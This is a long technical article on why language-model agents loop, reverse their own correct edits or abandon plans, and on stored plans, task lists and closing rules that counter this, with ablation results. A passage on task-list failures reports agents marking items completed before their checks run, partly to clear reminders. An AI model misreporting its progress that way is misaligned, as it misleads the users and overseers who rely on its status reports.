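# Plans, task lists and commitment devices that keep language-model agents from undoing their own work

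## Why agents undo their own work, and what commitment can cost

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result. Companies use such agents to repair software, search the web and operate office programs, sometimes for hours on a single task. Because the model makes a new choice at every step, an agent sometimes repeats an action that produced nothing new, reverses its own correct edit or abandons a plan halfway through. Developers respond by adding commitment devices, which are anything in the surrounding software that makes a past decision harder to change than a new one, such as a stored plan or a rule that closes finished work. These devices protect bad decisions as well as good ones, so their value depends on how often the agent's early decisions are right.

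### The agent loop, the scaffold and the context

A coding agent might be asked to fix a calendar program that shows users in Helsinki their appointments two hours late. The program converts universal time to local time twice, once when it saves an appointment and again when it displays it. Removing either conversion fixes the bug. The "save fix" removes the conversion on saving, which also means changing the reminder e-mails and other code that reads stored times. The "display fix" removes the conversion from every screen that shows a time. In this example, each fix takes five edits.

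The agent follows the usual program-repair cycle, which *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) describes as inspecting code, proposing a patch, running tests and revising. It picks the save fix and makes two of the five edits. The tests now show reminder e-mails going out with the wrong hour, as expected with three edits left. The agent treats the failure as a new bug and restores the conversion on saving, which makes the appointments late again. Then it starts on the display fix, reaches a similar half-finished state and goes back to the save fix.

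Users of the coding tool Cursor have reported similar loops. *Getting stuck in a loop*, a post on the Cursor forum, describes a fix that causes a new error, whose fix brings back the original bug. A 2026 bug report, *Composer 2 keeps reverting and reapplying code changes repeatedly*, describes the cycle starting without a clear trigger.

*Position* (2025) stresses that the language model is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one step to the next. A program sends it text and it returns text, and any appearance of persistence comes from earlier text that the program sends again. The text available to the model when it makes a decision is its context. At the calendar agent's twelfth step, the context might contain standing instructions, the user's request and a transcript of the first eleven steps. The scaffold, which some authors call a harness, is the software around the model that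 supplies its prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes the length of context a model can handle from memory, which is whether information from one step remains available at a later one. Even if a scaffold saves every step to disk, the model can't use that record unless something puts it back into the context.

Long tasks outgrow the context. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 154 turns and 8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem on one set of software problems. Models also perform worse as the context fills, which researchers call context rot. Scaffolds therefore use compression, which means shortening or dropping older history so that it fits. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes the method used in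 Claude Code, Codex CLI, OpenHands and other common scaffolds. When the context is almost full, a model summarizes what has happened so far, and the agent continues with that summary in place of the full transcript.

The model no longer receives anything the summary omits, even if the scaffold stores the full history, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that later decisions can then contradict the original conversation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that, in real user sessions, compression dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times more often than specifications of what to build. The calendar agent's summary would probably keep "show local time" but might well drop "leave the display code alone". Timing also matters, because a scaffold that compresses at fixed intervals may do so in the middle of a subgoal, a part of the task that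 the agent can finish and check separately.

### Four failures

The simplest failure is repeating an action. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a repeat as the same tool call with the same arguments returning the same observation. In one example, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. Running tests again after an edit is different, since the result may be new. From here on, a loop means any repetition or cycle of actions that brings no new information or progress. The calendar agent is in a loop even though no two consecutive actions are the same, so a detector that looks only for identical consecutive calls would miss it.

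A reversal is an action that undoes earlier work without new evidence against that work. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, traced one in an agent repairing Django, a framework for building websites. At turn 34 the agent wrote a patch identical to the reference solution, and the patch passed the full test suite when the researchers ran it. Fourteen steps later the agent attempted the same fix again, but replaced a larger block of text and deleted an assignment that the program needed. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) counts code elements that an agent removes after adding them, or adds again after deleting them. This count is easy to automate, but it also includes cases where an agent withdraws a bad edit for a good reason, which are not reversals by this definition. In the calendar example, the failing e-mail test was new information, but it showed that the save fix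 was unfinished and gave no reason to think the fix was wrong.

An agent can abandon a plan without undoing any work, for example by announcing five edits, making two and drifting to something else. Replanning means replacing the current plan with a newly written one. Under the grading instructions in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), an agent that explicitly revises its remaining plan is judged against the revised version, while steps it drops without revising the plan count against it. Silent abandonment is especially damaging in software, where making only two of five edits can leave the program in a worse state than making none.

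Finally, an agent may redo finished work. It completes the save fix, sees the tests pass, and then reopens the e-mail code to rewrite it. Across the five models and two scaffolds in *Termination Lag* (2026), roughly a third to more than half of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct patch. Some of those steps are checks the agent needs, since it isn't told that the patch is correct, but each further edit could break the patch.

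### Three causes

Agents sometimes repeat work because the record of it is missing. Chen and colleagues tested this in *DeLoop* with 300 histories from a small model, Qwen3-8B, each ending just before the model's next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the record of the latest completed tool call and one without it. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and 48.8% when it was deleted. The versions differed only in that record, so deleting it caused the increase, at least for immediate repeats by this model.

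An agent that works from a summary of its history can lose track of its progress even when the summary keeps the facts. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) replayed the final decision of runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications, with different versions of the history. The agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples when given a summary with a budget of about 2,000 tokens, in 66.6% when given the full history, and in 77.2% when given only the most recent steps. Keeping only the recent steps loses more facts than summarizing does, so missing facts cannot be the whole explanation. Min and colleagues suggest that a summary turns an ordered series of actions into a general statement of progress, though they add that their experiments do not fully separate lost information from information that the model failed to use. *Adapting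 Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) tested newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3, and found that tighter compression hurt reliability across repeated runs more than it hurt the ability to solve a task at all. The agents also took extra steps, which suggested that they were trying to reconstruct what they had lost.

An out-of-date record has a similar effect, because the context doesn't show what has changed since the record was made. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave a model a correct function that encodes text by shifting each letter four places, along with a failure report from an earlier version that wrongly shifted letters by twelve. In all five runs, the model changed the four back to twelve. The report's inputs and expected outputs were correct, but the failure it described was in code that no longer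 existed.

In other cases, the agent has the record but doesn't use it. In a quarter of the compressed runs in the *DeLoop* experiments, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. Storing more history does little to prevent such repeats.

The remaining cause is that the model judges two close options differently each time. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and when two continuations are nearly equally likely, a trivial difference can change which one it chooses. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the same coding agents ten times on the same problems. Runs diverged early even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove chance from the choice of tokens. In one pair of runs on a Django task, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run then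 searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Vague instructions make this worse. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), one measure of agreement between runs was 0.72 on structured tasks and 0.52 on ambiguous ones.

These experiments compare separate runs, but a reversal happens within one run, so applying the results to reversals requires an inference. The inference seems reasonable because the context changes slightly at each step, and a choice that varies across runs could also vary across steps. Chen and colleagues also have some evidence from within runs. At 250 points where an agent had looped, the untrained model rated the action that later broke the loop above the looping action 49.6% of the time. That average is near chance, but it does not establish that the model rated the two actions almost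 equally at each point.

When an agent reverses an earlier decision, its builder can often work out why. If the decision is missing from the context at that step, storing it should help. If it is present, the builder can sample the next action several times from the same context. When nearly all the samples undo the decision, the model is probably not using the record. A split between the two fixes suggests a near-tie.

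### Needless reopening and lock-in

Reopening means returning to a decision or subgoal that the agent or scaffold had recorded as settled. Reopening without a new reason wastes steps and puts correct work at risk. The opposite error is lock-in, continuing with a mistaken decision because a commitment device protects it. If the calendar's times were late because the server clock was wrong, neither fix would work, and a rule that held the agent to the save fix would only prolong the search. Agents can persist with mistakes even without such a rule. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of command-line coding agents, concludes that once an agent commits to a wrong diagnosis, further repair attempts are unlikely to help.

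A test by Gao and colleagues showed both errors. They started a small model from correct and from wrong programs, 135 times each, with and without a guard. The guard accepted a new patch only if it passed an additional set of tests, and otherwise kept the last good version. The model broke 13 of the 135 correct programs without the guard and none with it. But the guard also rejected useful changes, so the number of wrong programs repaired fell from 100 to 93. The evidence is limited, since all 13 breakages came from 3 of the 27 tasks, and the trade-off could look different with a stronger model or a better guard. Still, any device that makes decisions harder to change tends both to protect good work and to block useful changes.

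### A model of switching against dead ends

A small calculation illustrates the size of the trade-off. Suppose two approaches are equally good and each needs k consecutive steps. At every step after the first, the agent stays with its current approach with probability q. Otherwise it switches and loses its progress, and that step counts as the first step of the other approach.

Let E(j) be the expected number of steps until the agent has first made j steps in a row on one approach. E(1) is 1, because any first step counts. From a row of j, one more step either completes a row of j + 1, with probability q, or throws the agent back to a row of 1, from which it needs another E(j+1) − 1 steps on average. Hence

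E(j+1) = E(j) + 1 + (1 − q)(E(j+1) − 1),

which simplifies to E(j+1) = 1 + E(j)/q. Applying this repeatedly from E(1) = 1 gives

E(k) = 1 + 1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/q^(k−1),

the sum of q^(−i) for i from 0 to k − 1. For five steps and q = 0.5 the sum is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31.

| Probability of staying, q | Expected steps, k = 5 | Expected steps, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 1,023 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 33.3 |
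| 0.9 | 6.2 | 16.8 |
| 1 (full commitment) | 5 | 10 |

An agent that tosses a coin at each step takes six times as long as a committed one on a five-step job, and it will hardly ever finish a ten-step job. On the five-step job, raising the agent's level of commitment, q, from 0.5 to 0.9 saves about 25 steps, but raising it from 0.9 to full commitment saves little more than one.

Now suppose the first choice is a dead end with probability w. A fully committed agent loses m steps before finding out and then completes the other approach, so its expected total is 5 + wm steps. Assume that the re-deciding agent can leave a dead end without losing any steps, so that with q = 0.9 it still needs about 6.2. With m = 10, the committed agent needs 6 steps at w = 0.1, slightly fewer than the re-deciding agent, but 7 at w = 0.2. The two break even at w of about 0.12. Longer jobs favour commitment. With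 k = 10 and the same m, the break-even point rises to about 0.68. On the five-step job, the committed agent beats the coin-tossing agent even if its first choice is always a dead end, needing 15 steps compared with 31.

The model makes the simplifying assumptions that all steps take the same effort, q never changes, at most one approach is a dead end, and a switch destroys all progress. Real agents usually carry something over, such as knowledge of which files matter, so they lose less by switching than the formula implies. The assumption that most favors the wavering agent is that it leaves dead ends immediately. An agent that switched at random, one step in ten, would spend ten steps on average in a dead end before leaving, as many as the committed agent loses. The agent that wins at w = 0.2 therefore wavers a little between good approaches but recognizes a bad one at once. The formula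 assumes that this agent already knows what should count as enough evidence to leave an approach, which is a question for the theory of plan revision.

### Five remedies

Builders have five main ways to keep an agent on course, and these address different causes of undone work. A stored plan with a task list keeps the chosen approach and the remaining steps outside the conversation, so the scaffold can restore them after compression. A loop detector compares new actions with earlier ones and intervenes when they bring nothing new, even if the model overlooks its own record. A decision log stores choices, the reasons for them and the rejected options. An agent in *Editing as Language* (2026) produced a very small one when it cut its own history down to notes of which fix it had replaced and which was final. A reflection memory stores lessons the model writes about its own failures and reads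 on later attempts or steps. A closing rule marks a subgoal as finished once it passes a check and permits reopening only on stated grounds, such as a newly failing test.

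## Storing a plan and a task list outside the conversation

Builders often split a stored plan into two parts. The first is the plan itself, which sets out the approach, the files involved and how to test the result, and should rarely change. The second is a task list, which breaks the work into items and records the status of each, so it changes whenever the agent finishes something.

### Items, states and the update tool

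The smallest workable task list has two fields per item. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide for developers who build their own scaffold around that coding model, each item has a description and a status of pending, in progress or completed. The model changes the list by calling a tool named `update_plan`. In Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, each item also has an identifier and a label to display while it is active, and a fourth status, deleted, marks items the agent no longer needs.

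It is worth adding one more field, the check that will show that the item is finished. An item then looks like this:

```
{ "id": 6,
  "item": "Switch the calendar export to times.py",
  "done_when": "export tests pass",
  "status": "in_progress" }
```

A scaffold can run a list of such items in five steps.

1. The model decides whether the task needs a list. Claude Code's usual threshold is three or more distinct actions. OpenAI instructs its model to skip the list for roughly the easiest quarter of tasks, and never to write a plan with a single step.
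2. The model calls the tool to create the items. The scaffold rejects malformed ones, saves the rest and returns the saved list.
3. The model marks an item as in progress before working on it, and as completed once its check passes.
4. If the work turns out differently than expected, the model adds, rewords or deletes items and gives a reason.
5. When the model tries to stop, the scaffold looks for open items. If it finds any, it sends the model a reminder instead of ending the run.

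The last step comes from OpenDev, an open-source command-line coding agent that its developer describes in detail in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026). OpenAI leaves this step to the model, which must mark every item as done, blocked or cancelled before it finishes. But OpenAI's tool has no status for blocked or cancelled items, so a builder who copies it should add both.

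Most designs allow only one item to be in progress. Spring (2026), which offers a version of Claude Code's list for Java programs, argues that this makes the agent work through the items in order instead of jumping between them. The limit also helps after an interruption, because the active item shows which part of the code may be half edited. OpenAI's tool allows "at most one" active item, while *chore(core) Update prompt for gpt-5.1 (#6588)*, a revision of the prompt for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, specifies exactly one. "At most one" is easier to enforce because no item is active before the work starts or after it ends.

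The limit assumes a single worker. Early versions of OpenDev gave the main agent's helpers, called subagents, the same tools as the main agent, and they conflicted when both tried to update the list at once. Bui took the list tools away from the subagents, so that only the main agent keeps the list.

### Rewriting the list or updating one item

With `update_plan`, the model sends the entire list every time something changes. Claude Code's current Task tools, which replaced the older TodoWrite tool, let the model create one item, or change one item by its identifier. For ten items, resending the full list takes 11 calls, one to create it with the first item active and one after each item to mark it complete and start the next. Each call contains all ten items, so the model writes 110 entries in total. Updating by identifier takes 30 calls, ten to create the items and twenty to start and finish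 them, but each call is short, and the model can often send several at once.

Cost probably matters less than the risk that a model rewriting the list will drop or reword an item without noticing, since nothing links the new wording to the old. The scaffold can catch this by comparing the two versions and rejecting any new list that is missing an unfinished item, unless the model explains why. OpenAI's tool already has an optional explanation field, which a builder could make compulsory in that case.

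Updating one item leaves the others alone, but the model has to identify the right one. List positions make poor identifiers because inserting an item shifts every later number. Growably (2026), a software vendor, found numeric positions fragile and error-prone and replaced them with labels. Claude Code assigns each item an identifier and returns it after creating the item. A proposal for Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs that display their work, combines the two methods by giving each plan its own identifier and replacing that plan's whole content with each update.

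For short lists with a single agent, rewriting is simpler, and the comparison check makes it safe enough. Identifiers are better when a list is long or when other programs need to track particular items.

### Showing the list to the model

The easiest way to show the list is to leave each tool call in the history. But as the agent works, the latest copy gets further from the end of the context, and outdated copies accumulate before it.

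*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes how the general-purpose agent Manus kept its task list in a file called `todo.md`. Manus rewrote the file as it completed items, which put the goals back at the end of the context each time. Ji calls this recitation. He reasoned that a model attends less to material in the middle of a long context, and a typical Manus task took about 50 tool calls. He reports no comparison with runs that lacked the file.

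Manus later gave up the practice. In an October 2025 webinar, transcribed in Yuntao Zhang's *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, Ji estimated that a third of all actions in some runs from that spring went to updating the list, which would be about 17 calls in a typical task. Manus had since moved the plan to a separate planner agent, which the main agent called as a tool. Ji added that `todo.md` still gave good results and that Manus made the change to save tokens.

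Manus used model actions on the list because the model had to recite it itself. A scaffold can instead add a fresh copy to each request and remove the previous one, which uses none of the model's actions. The copy should go at the end of the context because model providers charge less for text they have just processed, but only up to the first change. Ji gives 2025 prices for Claude Sonnet of $3 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million repeated ones. At those prices, changing a list at the top of a 100,000-token context raises the cost of the next request from about 3 cents to about 30. Changing a list at the end affects only the last few hundred or thousand tokens.

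OpenDev's scaffold adds reminders when particular events occur, such as the model trying to stop with items still open, rather than relying on constant repetition. A reasonable starting point for a new scaffold is to show the list after every compression and whenever the model tries to stop, and more often only if the agent drifts.

### A ten-step refactoring through compression

If a task list is kept only in the transcript, the summary that replaces the transcript may omit or change it. The scaffold therefore needs its own copy, in memory for a single session or in a file if the work must survive a restart. According to Daniel Vaughan's *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026), Codex stores the plan separately and refers to it in the prompts it uses for compression and for continuing a long task.

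Suppose the calendar agent has fixed the late appointments and must now refactor the program, which means reorganizing the code without changing what it does. Several parts of the program convert times with their own functions, and all of them should instead use one new file, `times.py`. The agent writes a task list with ten items. While looking for the code for item 7, which concerns text messages, it discovers that the program doesn't send any, so it marks the item as deleted.

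The context fills up during item 6. The agent has already edited the export code and run the tests but hasn't yet called the update tool. The scaffold summarizes the transcript and adds the stored list word for word.

| ID | Item | Done when | Before compression and in the new context | After the agent's next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write tests that record the times now shown | tests pass on the old code | completed | completed |
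| 2 | Create `times.py` with one conversion function | tests for both yearly clock changes pass | completed | completed |
| 3 | Switch the day view to `times.py` | day-view tests pass | completed | completed |
| 4 | Switch the week view to `times.py` | week-view tests pass | completed | completed |
| 5 | Switch the reminder e-mails to `times.py` | e-mail tests pass | completed | completed |
| 6 | Switch the calendar export to `times.py` | export tests pass | in progress | completed |
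| 7 | Switch the text-message reminders to `times.py` | message tests pass | deleted | deleted |
| 8 | Switch the search results to `times.py` | search tests pass | pending | in progress |
| 9 | Delete the old conversion functions | a search finds no code that uses them | pending | pending |
| 10 | Run the full test suite | all tests pass | pending | pending |

When the agent resumes, the list is slightly out of date because the work on item 6 is already finished. The agent runs the export tests, sees them pass, and moves on to item 8. The only extra work is one test run. Without the "done when" column, the agent would have to reread the export code to find out how far it had got, or might edit the code again.

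A free-form summary of the same moment could easily be "most of the program now uses `times.py`; export in progress". The model can't tell from that whether the e-mails are finished, and it may look for the text-message code again. Item 7 stays visible because the model might well add it again if the scaffold removed deleted items from the list.

Manus applied a similar idea to the summary. Ji had tried to improve the wording of the summary prompt, but got more stable results by giving the model a form to fill in, with fields such as the files it had changed, the user's goal and where it had left off.

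A restart adds another risk, because somebody may have edited the code while the agent was stopped. The scaffold can save the code's version number with the task list. If the number has changed when the agent resumes, the agent should rerun the checks on completed items before treating them as done.

### Rules in the prompt, rules in code and approval by a person

A rule in the prompt is easy to write, but the model can ignore it. OpenAI's published definition of `update_plan` gives the permitted states and the limit of one active item only in the descriptions, so the definition alone would accept a list with four items in progress. An open-source agent whose Rust code is on docs.rs enforces the limit by returning an error if an update has two active steps, and it also rejects empty steps. Claude Code's scaffold corrects some small mistakes instead of rejecting the call, such as when the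 model writes `task_id` where the tool expects `taskId`.

Builders can also withhold a tool from an agent. Docker's agent software stores a plan for each session and lets a builder give an agent the tool for reading the plan but not the one for rewriting it. OpenDev hands planning to a subagent that has no tools for changing files. An earlier version of OpenDev switched the main agent into a restricted planning state and relied on the agent to switch back. The agent sometimes failed to do so, and could then only read files until a person stepped in.

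Code of this kind checks the form of the list. It doesn't detect items that are too vague to be useful, and it can't verify that an item marked complete is actually done unless it also runs the item's test.

A person can judge the plan's content, ideally before the agent has changed anything. OpenDev's planner reads the code and writes a file with seven sections: the goal, context, files to modify, files to create, implementation steps, verification criteria, and risks. The user approves the plan or sends it back with comments. In the original calendar bug, someone could have pointed out at this stage that other programs read the stored times, which made the display fix safer. If the agent later discovers a deeper problem, it can call the planner again on the current code.

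Builders should check that the approval step exists. Docker's tool for leaving plan mode confirms that a plan exists and reports it as ready for review, but the surrounding application has to ask the user. If the builder leaves that out, the agent may carry on with a plan that nobody has read. Requiring approval also makes the agent wait, and in an unattended run nobody is there to approve the plan. OpenDev therefore plans only when the user asks for it or when the wording of the request suggests it, and OpenAI recommends Codex's plan mode for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. For longer work, OpenAI suggests a template file, `PLANS.md`, for Codex to follow.

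### Plan files in open-source repositories

Some developers save these plans alongside their code. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 GitHub repositories for plans in the folders associated with Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini. In May 2026 they found 85 files in ten repositories. One Salesforce project held 66 of these, and a single developer had contributed 64 of the 66.

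The search missed any plan that developers kept on their own machines, stored in another folder or deleted after use, so its results are weak evidence of how many people plan this way, but better evidence of what a plan contains. The average file had 178 lines. Implementation steps appeared in 54 files, the names of files or other locations in 46, and tests or other checks in 40. Abubakar and colleagues propose these three as the minimum for a usable plan. One of the files describes moving a WordPress plugin's automatic tests from one service to another. It lists the configuration files involved and requires the developers to confirm that the new service works before they retire the old one.

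Developers rarely revised the files. For 78 of the 85, the repository's history shows only one saved version, which suggests that people treat a plan as a record of a single task and don't update it afterward. An old plan is harmless to a person who knows the history, but an agent that finds it a year later may take it for current instructions, so finished plans need a date and a clear label marking them as finished.

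### How task lists fail

"Refactor time handling" is a bad item because the agent can mark it as completed at almost any point, and the item doesn't show where to resume after compression. Very small items are no better, since each one adds tool calls. A good item names a place, a change and a check, like those in the table. Items the agent might not get to also cause trouble. OpenAI instructs its model to include tests and broad refactorings in the plan only if it will do them now, and otherwise to list them separately as optional next steps.

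Stale items are more dangerous, because the model may act on them. In the experiment by Gao, Yang and Yang, the outdated failure report led a model to break a correct function. A second list is a common source of stale items. Vaughan describes developers who connected Codex to Linear or Jira, which software teams use to track tasks. The model sometimes recorded a finished step in Codex's own plan, sometimes in the outside system and sometimes in both, until the two disagreed. He advises choosing one place for the plan, switching off the other tool and stating the choice in the project's instructions.

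An agent can also mark items as completed too early. The revised Codex prompt lets the model mark every step as completed at once if it finished them all in a single pass. This saves calls, but makes it easy to tick off a step whose tests have not run. Reminders about open items can make this more likely, because if the scaffold only counts open items, ticking one off is enough to clear the reminder. The "done when" field helps if the check is decided by something other than the model's own impression, as the later section on closing subgoals discusses. As another safeguard, Cloudera's *Agent task management* treats delivery of the final result as a separate phase that is still required after every item is ticked.

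Finally, an agent may make calls to update a list that nobody reads, as in automated runs such as a nightly code review. Vaughan calls this measurable waste but gives no measurements. OpenAI made Codex's planning tool optional on 31 August 2026 and left it off by default. Anthropic has also switched its list tools off by default for models newer than Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, saying that these models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. It recommends turning the tools on only for applications that read the list, for instance to show progress to a user.

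According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.152.0* (2026), agents in existing projects may stop updating their plans after the upgrade, with no error message. Project instructions that mention the tool stay in the context, but the model can no longer follow them.

A builder can quickly test whether a model uses its task list by taking a saved context from the middle of a run, swapping two of the pending items, and sampling the next few actions several times with each version. If the agent does the same things either way, the list is not guiding its work. Whether the list raises the success rate has to be measured separately.

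## What stored plans change in measured performance

Researchers measure what a stored plan contributes with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a scaffold and leaves the rest unchanged. Only a few published ablations cover planning, and most are small. In the most informative one, a task list nearly doubled the success rate of a weak coding model. Two stronger models solved about as many problems either way, but cost more to run without the list.

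### Removing the task list from a coding agent

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a scaffold with parts they could switch on and off separately. Its planning component is a task list of the kind described in the previous section. The prompt instructs the model to write a plan before doing anything else. The model updates the plan through a tool, and the scaffold shows the current list before every turn. In the ablation, they removed the instructions, reminders, tool and displayed list together.

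The experiments covered three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model and one model from Mistral, tested on SWE-Bench Verified, which contains 500 real bug reports from Python projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which contains 89 command-line tasks. Each model attempted each task once per setting, with a 128,000-token context and compression switched on.

| Model | Benchmark | Success without list | Success with list | Cost per task without list | Cost per task with list |
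|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | SWE-Bench | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | SWE-Bench | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | SWE-Bench | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | SWE-Bench | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |
| Nemotron-3 30B | Terminal-Bench | 9.0% | 13.5% | $0.08 | $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | Terminal-Bench | 28.1% | 28.1% | $0.38 | $0.28 |
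| Nemotron-3 550B | Terminal-Bench | 46.1% | 44.9% | $2.52 | $2.43 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | Terminal-Bench | 39.3% | 37.1% | $3.71 | $2.22 |

The only statistically significant difference in success is the gain for the smallest model on SWE-Bench. The 550B model solved 339 problems without the list and 329 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But a test of this size could miss a real loss of two points, so the results don't establish that the list is harmless to strong models.

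Fan and colleagues ran significance tests on success rates but not on costs. However, the savings on SWE-Bench are about 30% for both strong models and are averaged over 500 problems, so chance is a less likely explanation. With the list, the cost per solved problem (cost divided by success rate) fell from about $4.90 to $3.50 for the 550B model and from $6.70 to $4.60 for Mistral's. For the 30B model it more than doubled, from roughly 15 cents to 36 cents, because the list kept that model working for much longer.

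With the list, the 120B model solved slightly fewer problems on SWE-Bench at a higher cost, and the same number on Terminal-Bench at a lower cost. These results don't fit a smooth shift in the benefit from accuracy to cost as models improve.

### Stopping too early and checking for too long

To explain these results, Fan and colleagues had another model label the purpose of each turn, such as finding code, fixing it or verifying the fix. Its labels matched those of human annotators about 94% of the time.

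Without the list, half of the 30B model's SWE-Bench runs lasted five turns or fewer, and 68.6% ended before the model had edited any code. With the list, the median run lasted 40 turns and only 27.8% ended without an edit. The whole gain in successful runs came from more runs reaching an edit. Among runs that reached one, about 43% succeeded without the list and 35% with it. These rates give no sign that the list improved the edits. They don't show that it made them worse either, since the runs that reached an edit without the list were probably on easier problems.

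The strong models almost always edited something, with or without a list, but then spent too many turns checking the edit. The list cut the median run from 108 turns to 74 for the 550B model and from 68 to 53 for Mistral's, and most of the turns it removed were verification. This is plausibly because a list has a last item, which gives the model a clear place to stop.

These savings did not come from less rework. Fan and colleagues counted edits to files that the agent had already edited. The 550B model averaged 4.6 such edits per problem both with and without the list, and Mistral's model averaged 3.0 with it and 3.3 without. The count is a crude measure because it includes good corrections as well as reversals. Still, this experiment gives little support for using a list to stop a strong model from undoing its own edits.

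The ablation also can't show which part of the planning component kept the weak model from quitting early. It may have been the list, the instruction to make one, or a reminder of unfinished work before every turn. A builder whose model quits early could first try something simpler, such as a scaffold that prevents a run from ending without an edit unless the model explains why none is needed. The effect does not extend to every model that sometimes quits early. The 120B model ended 24.4% of runs without an edit when it had the list and 15.6% when it didn't.

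### A to-do tool on short problems

A to-do list takes time and tokens even on tasks that don't need one. Szeider (2025) measured this in *CP-Agent* with an agent that turns puzzles and scheduling problems into constraint programs, in which the programmer states what a solution must satisfy and a solver searches for one. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 20 easy and 20 hard problems, each three times with a to-do tool and three times without.

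On the easy problems, success went from 59 to 60 out of 60 runs, while average token use rose from 15,000 to 44,000 and average time from 18 to 38 seconds. On the hard problems, success fell from 52 to 45 out of 60. Szeider reports no significance test. If the 60 runs in each condition were independent, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in six. Assuming independence overstates the evidence for a real drop, because three runs of the same problem carry less information than runs of three different problems.

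Results for individual problems are more striking than the total. The agent solved a basketball schedule, a crew assignment and the wolf, goat and cabbage river-crossing puzzle in all three runs without the tool and in none of the three runs with it. By chance, even a problem that the agent solves half the time would go from three successes to three failures in only one comparison in 64, so the tool probably changed how the agent worked on some of these problems. It may have helped on three hard problems, which gained four successes between them. The agent had never solved two of those three without the tool.

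Szeider suggests that keeping the list distracted the agent. Token counts suggest the failures had more than one cause. On the basketball schedule, the agent used about a quarter as many tokens with the tool as without it, so it gave up or declared success much sooner. On the river crossing, it used more than four times as many with the tool and still failed.

The agent in this test had no compression, so every earlier step stayed in its context and the list had nothing to restore. The experiment therefore measured the list's overhead but couldn't show its main benefit. This is the relevant comparison for short tasks that fit in the context, and Szeider now leaves the tool off by default.

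### Planning combined with other components

A planning instruction also shares the context with other instructions, and together they might work worse than each does alone. *More Is Not Always Better* (Ming Liu, 2026) tests all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

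Liu summarizes each component by its Shapley value. For planning, this is the average change in score when planning is added to the agent, taken over every order in which the five components could be added. Adding planning lowered the score by an average of 0.029 on HotpotQA and 0.057 on GSM8K, both on scales from 0 to 1.

A simpler comparison removes only planning from the full agent. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 24% to 42%. On HotpotQA it made almost no difference, with scores of 0.210 and 0.213. These are single runs on 100 questions each. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA, adding planning to an agent that had only tools raised the score from 0.369 to 0.399, but adding it to an agent with all the other components lowered the score from 0.405 to 0.372. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Liu reports hardly any difference between small sets of components and the full set.

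Liu calls the losses cross-component interference, but that name may overstate how much the components interfere with each other. On HotpotQA with the small model, a formula that gave each component one fixed effect predicted left-out results better than one that also included an effect for each pair. Planning itself seems to have slightly lowered performance there. Some components did change from harmful to helpful depending on which others were present, but none of the 20 largest such changes was individually significant.

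Differences between the tasks probably explain much of why these results seem to conflict with those of Fan and colleagues, whose weakest model gained the most from planning. Liu's planning component was a short paragraph asking the model to plan before each action, with no stored list, and each run had at most four steps. Nemotron-3 30B gained because the list kept it from quitting a long job, a benefit that matters little on a four-step question. A planning device that helps an agent with long repairs may still hinder it on short questions.

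### Following a plan, and following a bad one

A plan can also fail to help because the model ignores it or because the plan is poor. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied both possibilities in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software. The runs used GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The plan was a fixed workflow in the prompt with four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. The agent didn't write this plan or track its progress, so the results apply more directly to standing instructions than to task lists.

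They score how closely a run follows the plan by combining three fractions:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur. Order is the share that first occur in the right sequence. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and run combined, so it falls when the agent does something outside the plan. Suppose the calendar agent finds the code, patches it and stops. Coverage is 0.5, order is 0.5 and fidelity is 1, which gives a compliance of about 0.63.

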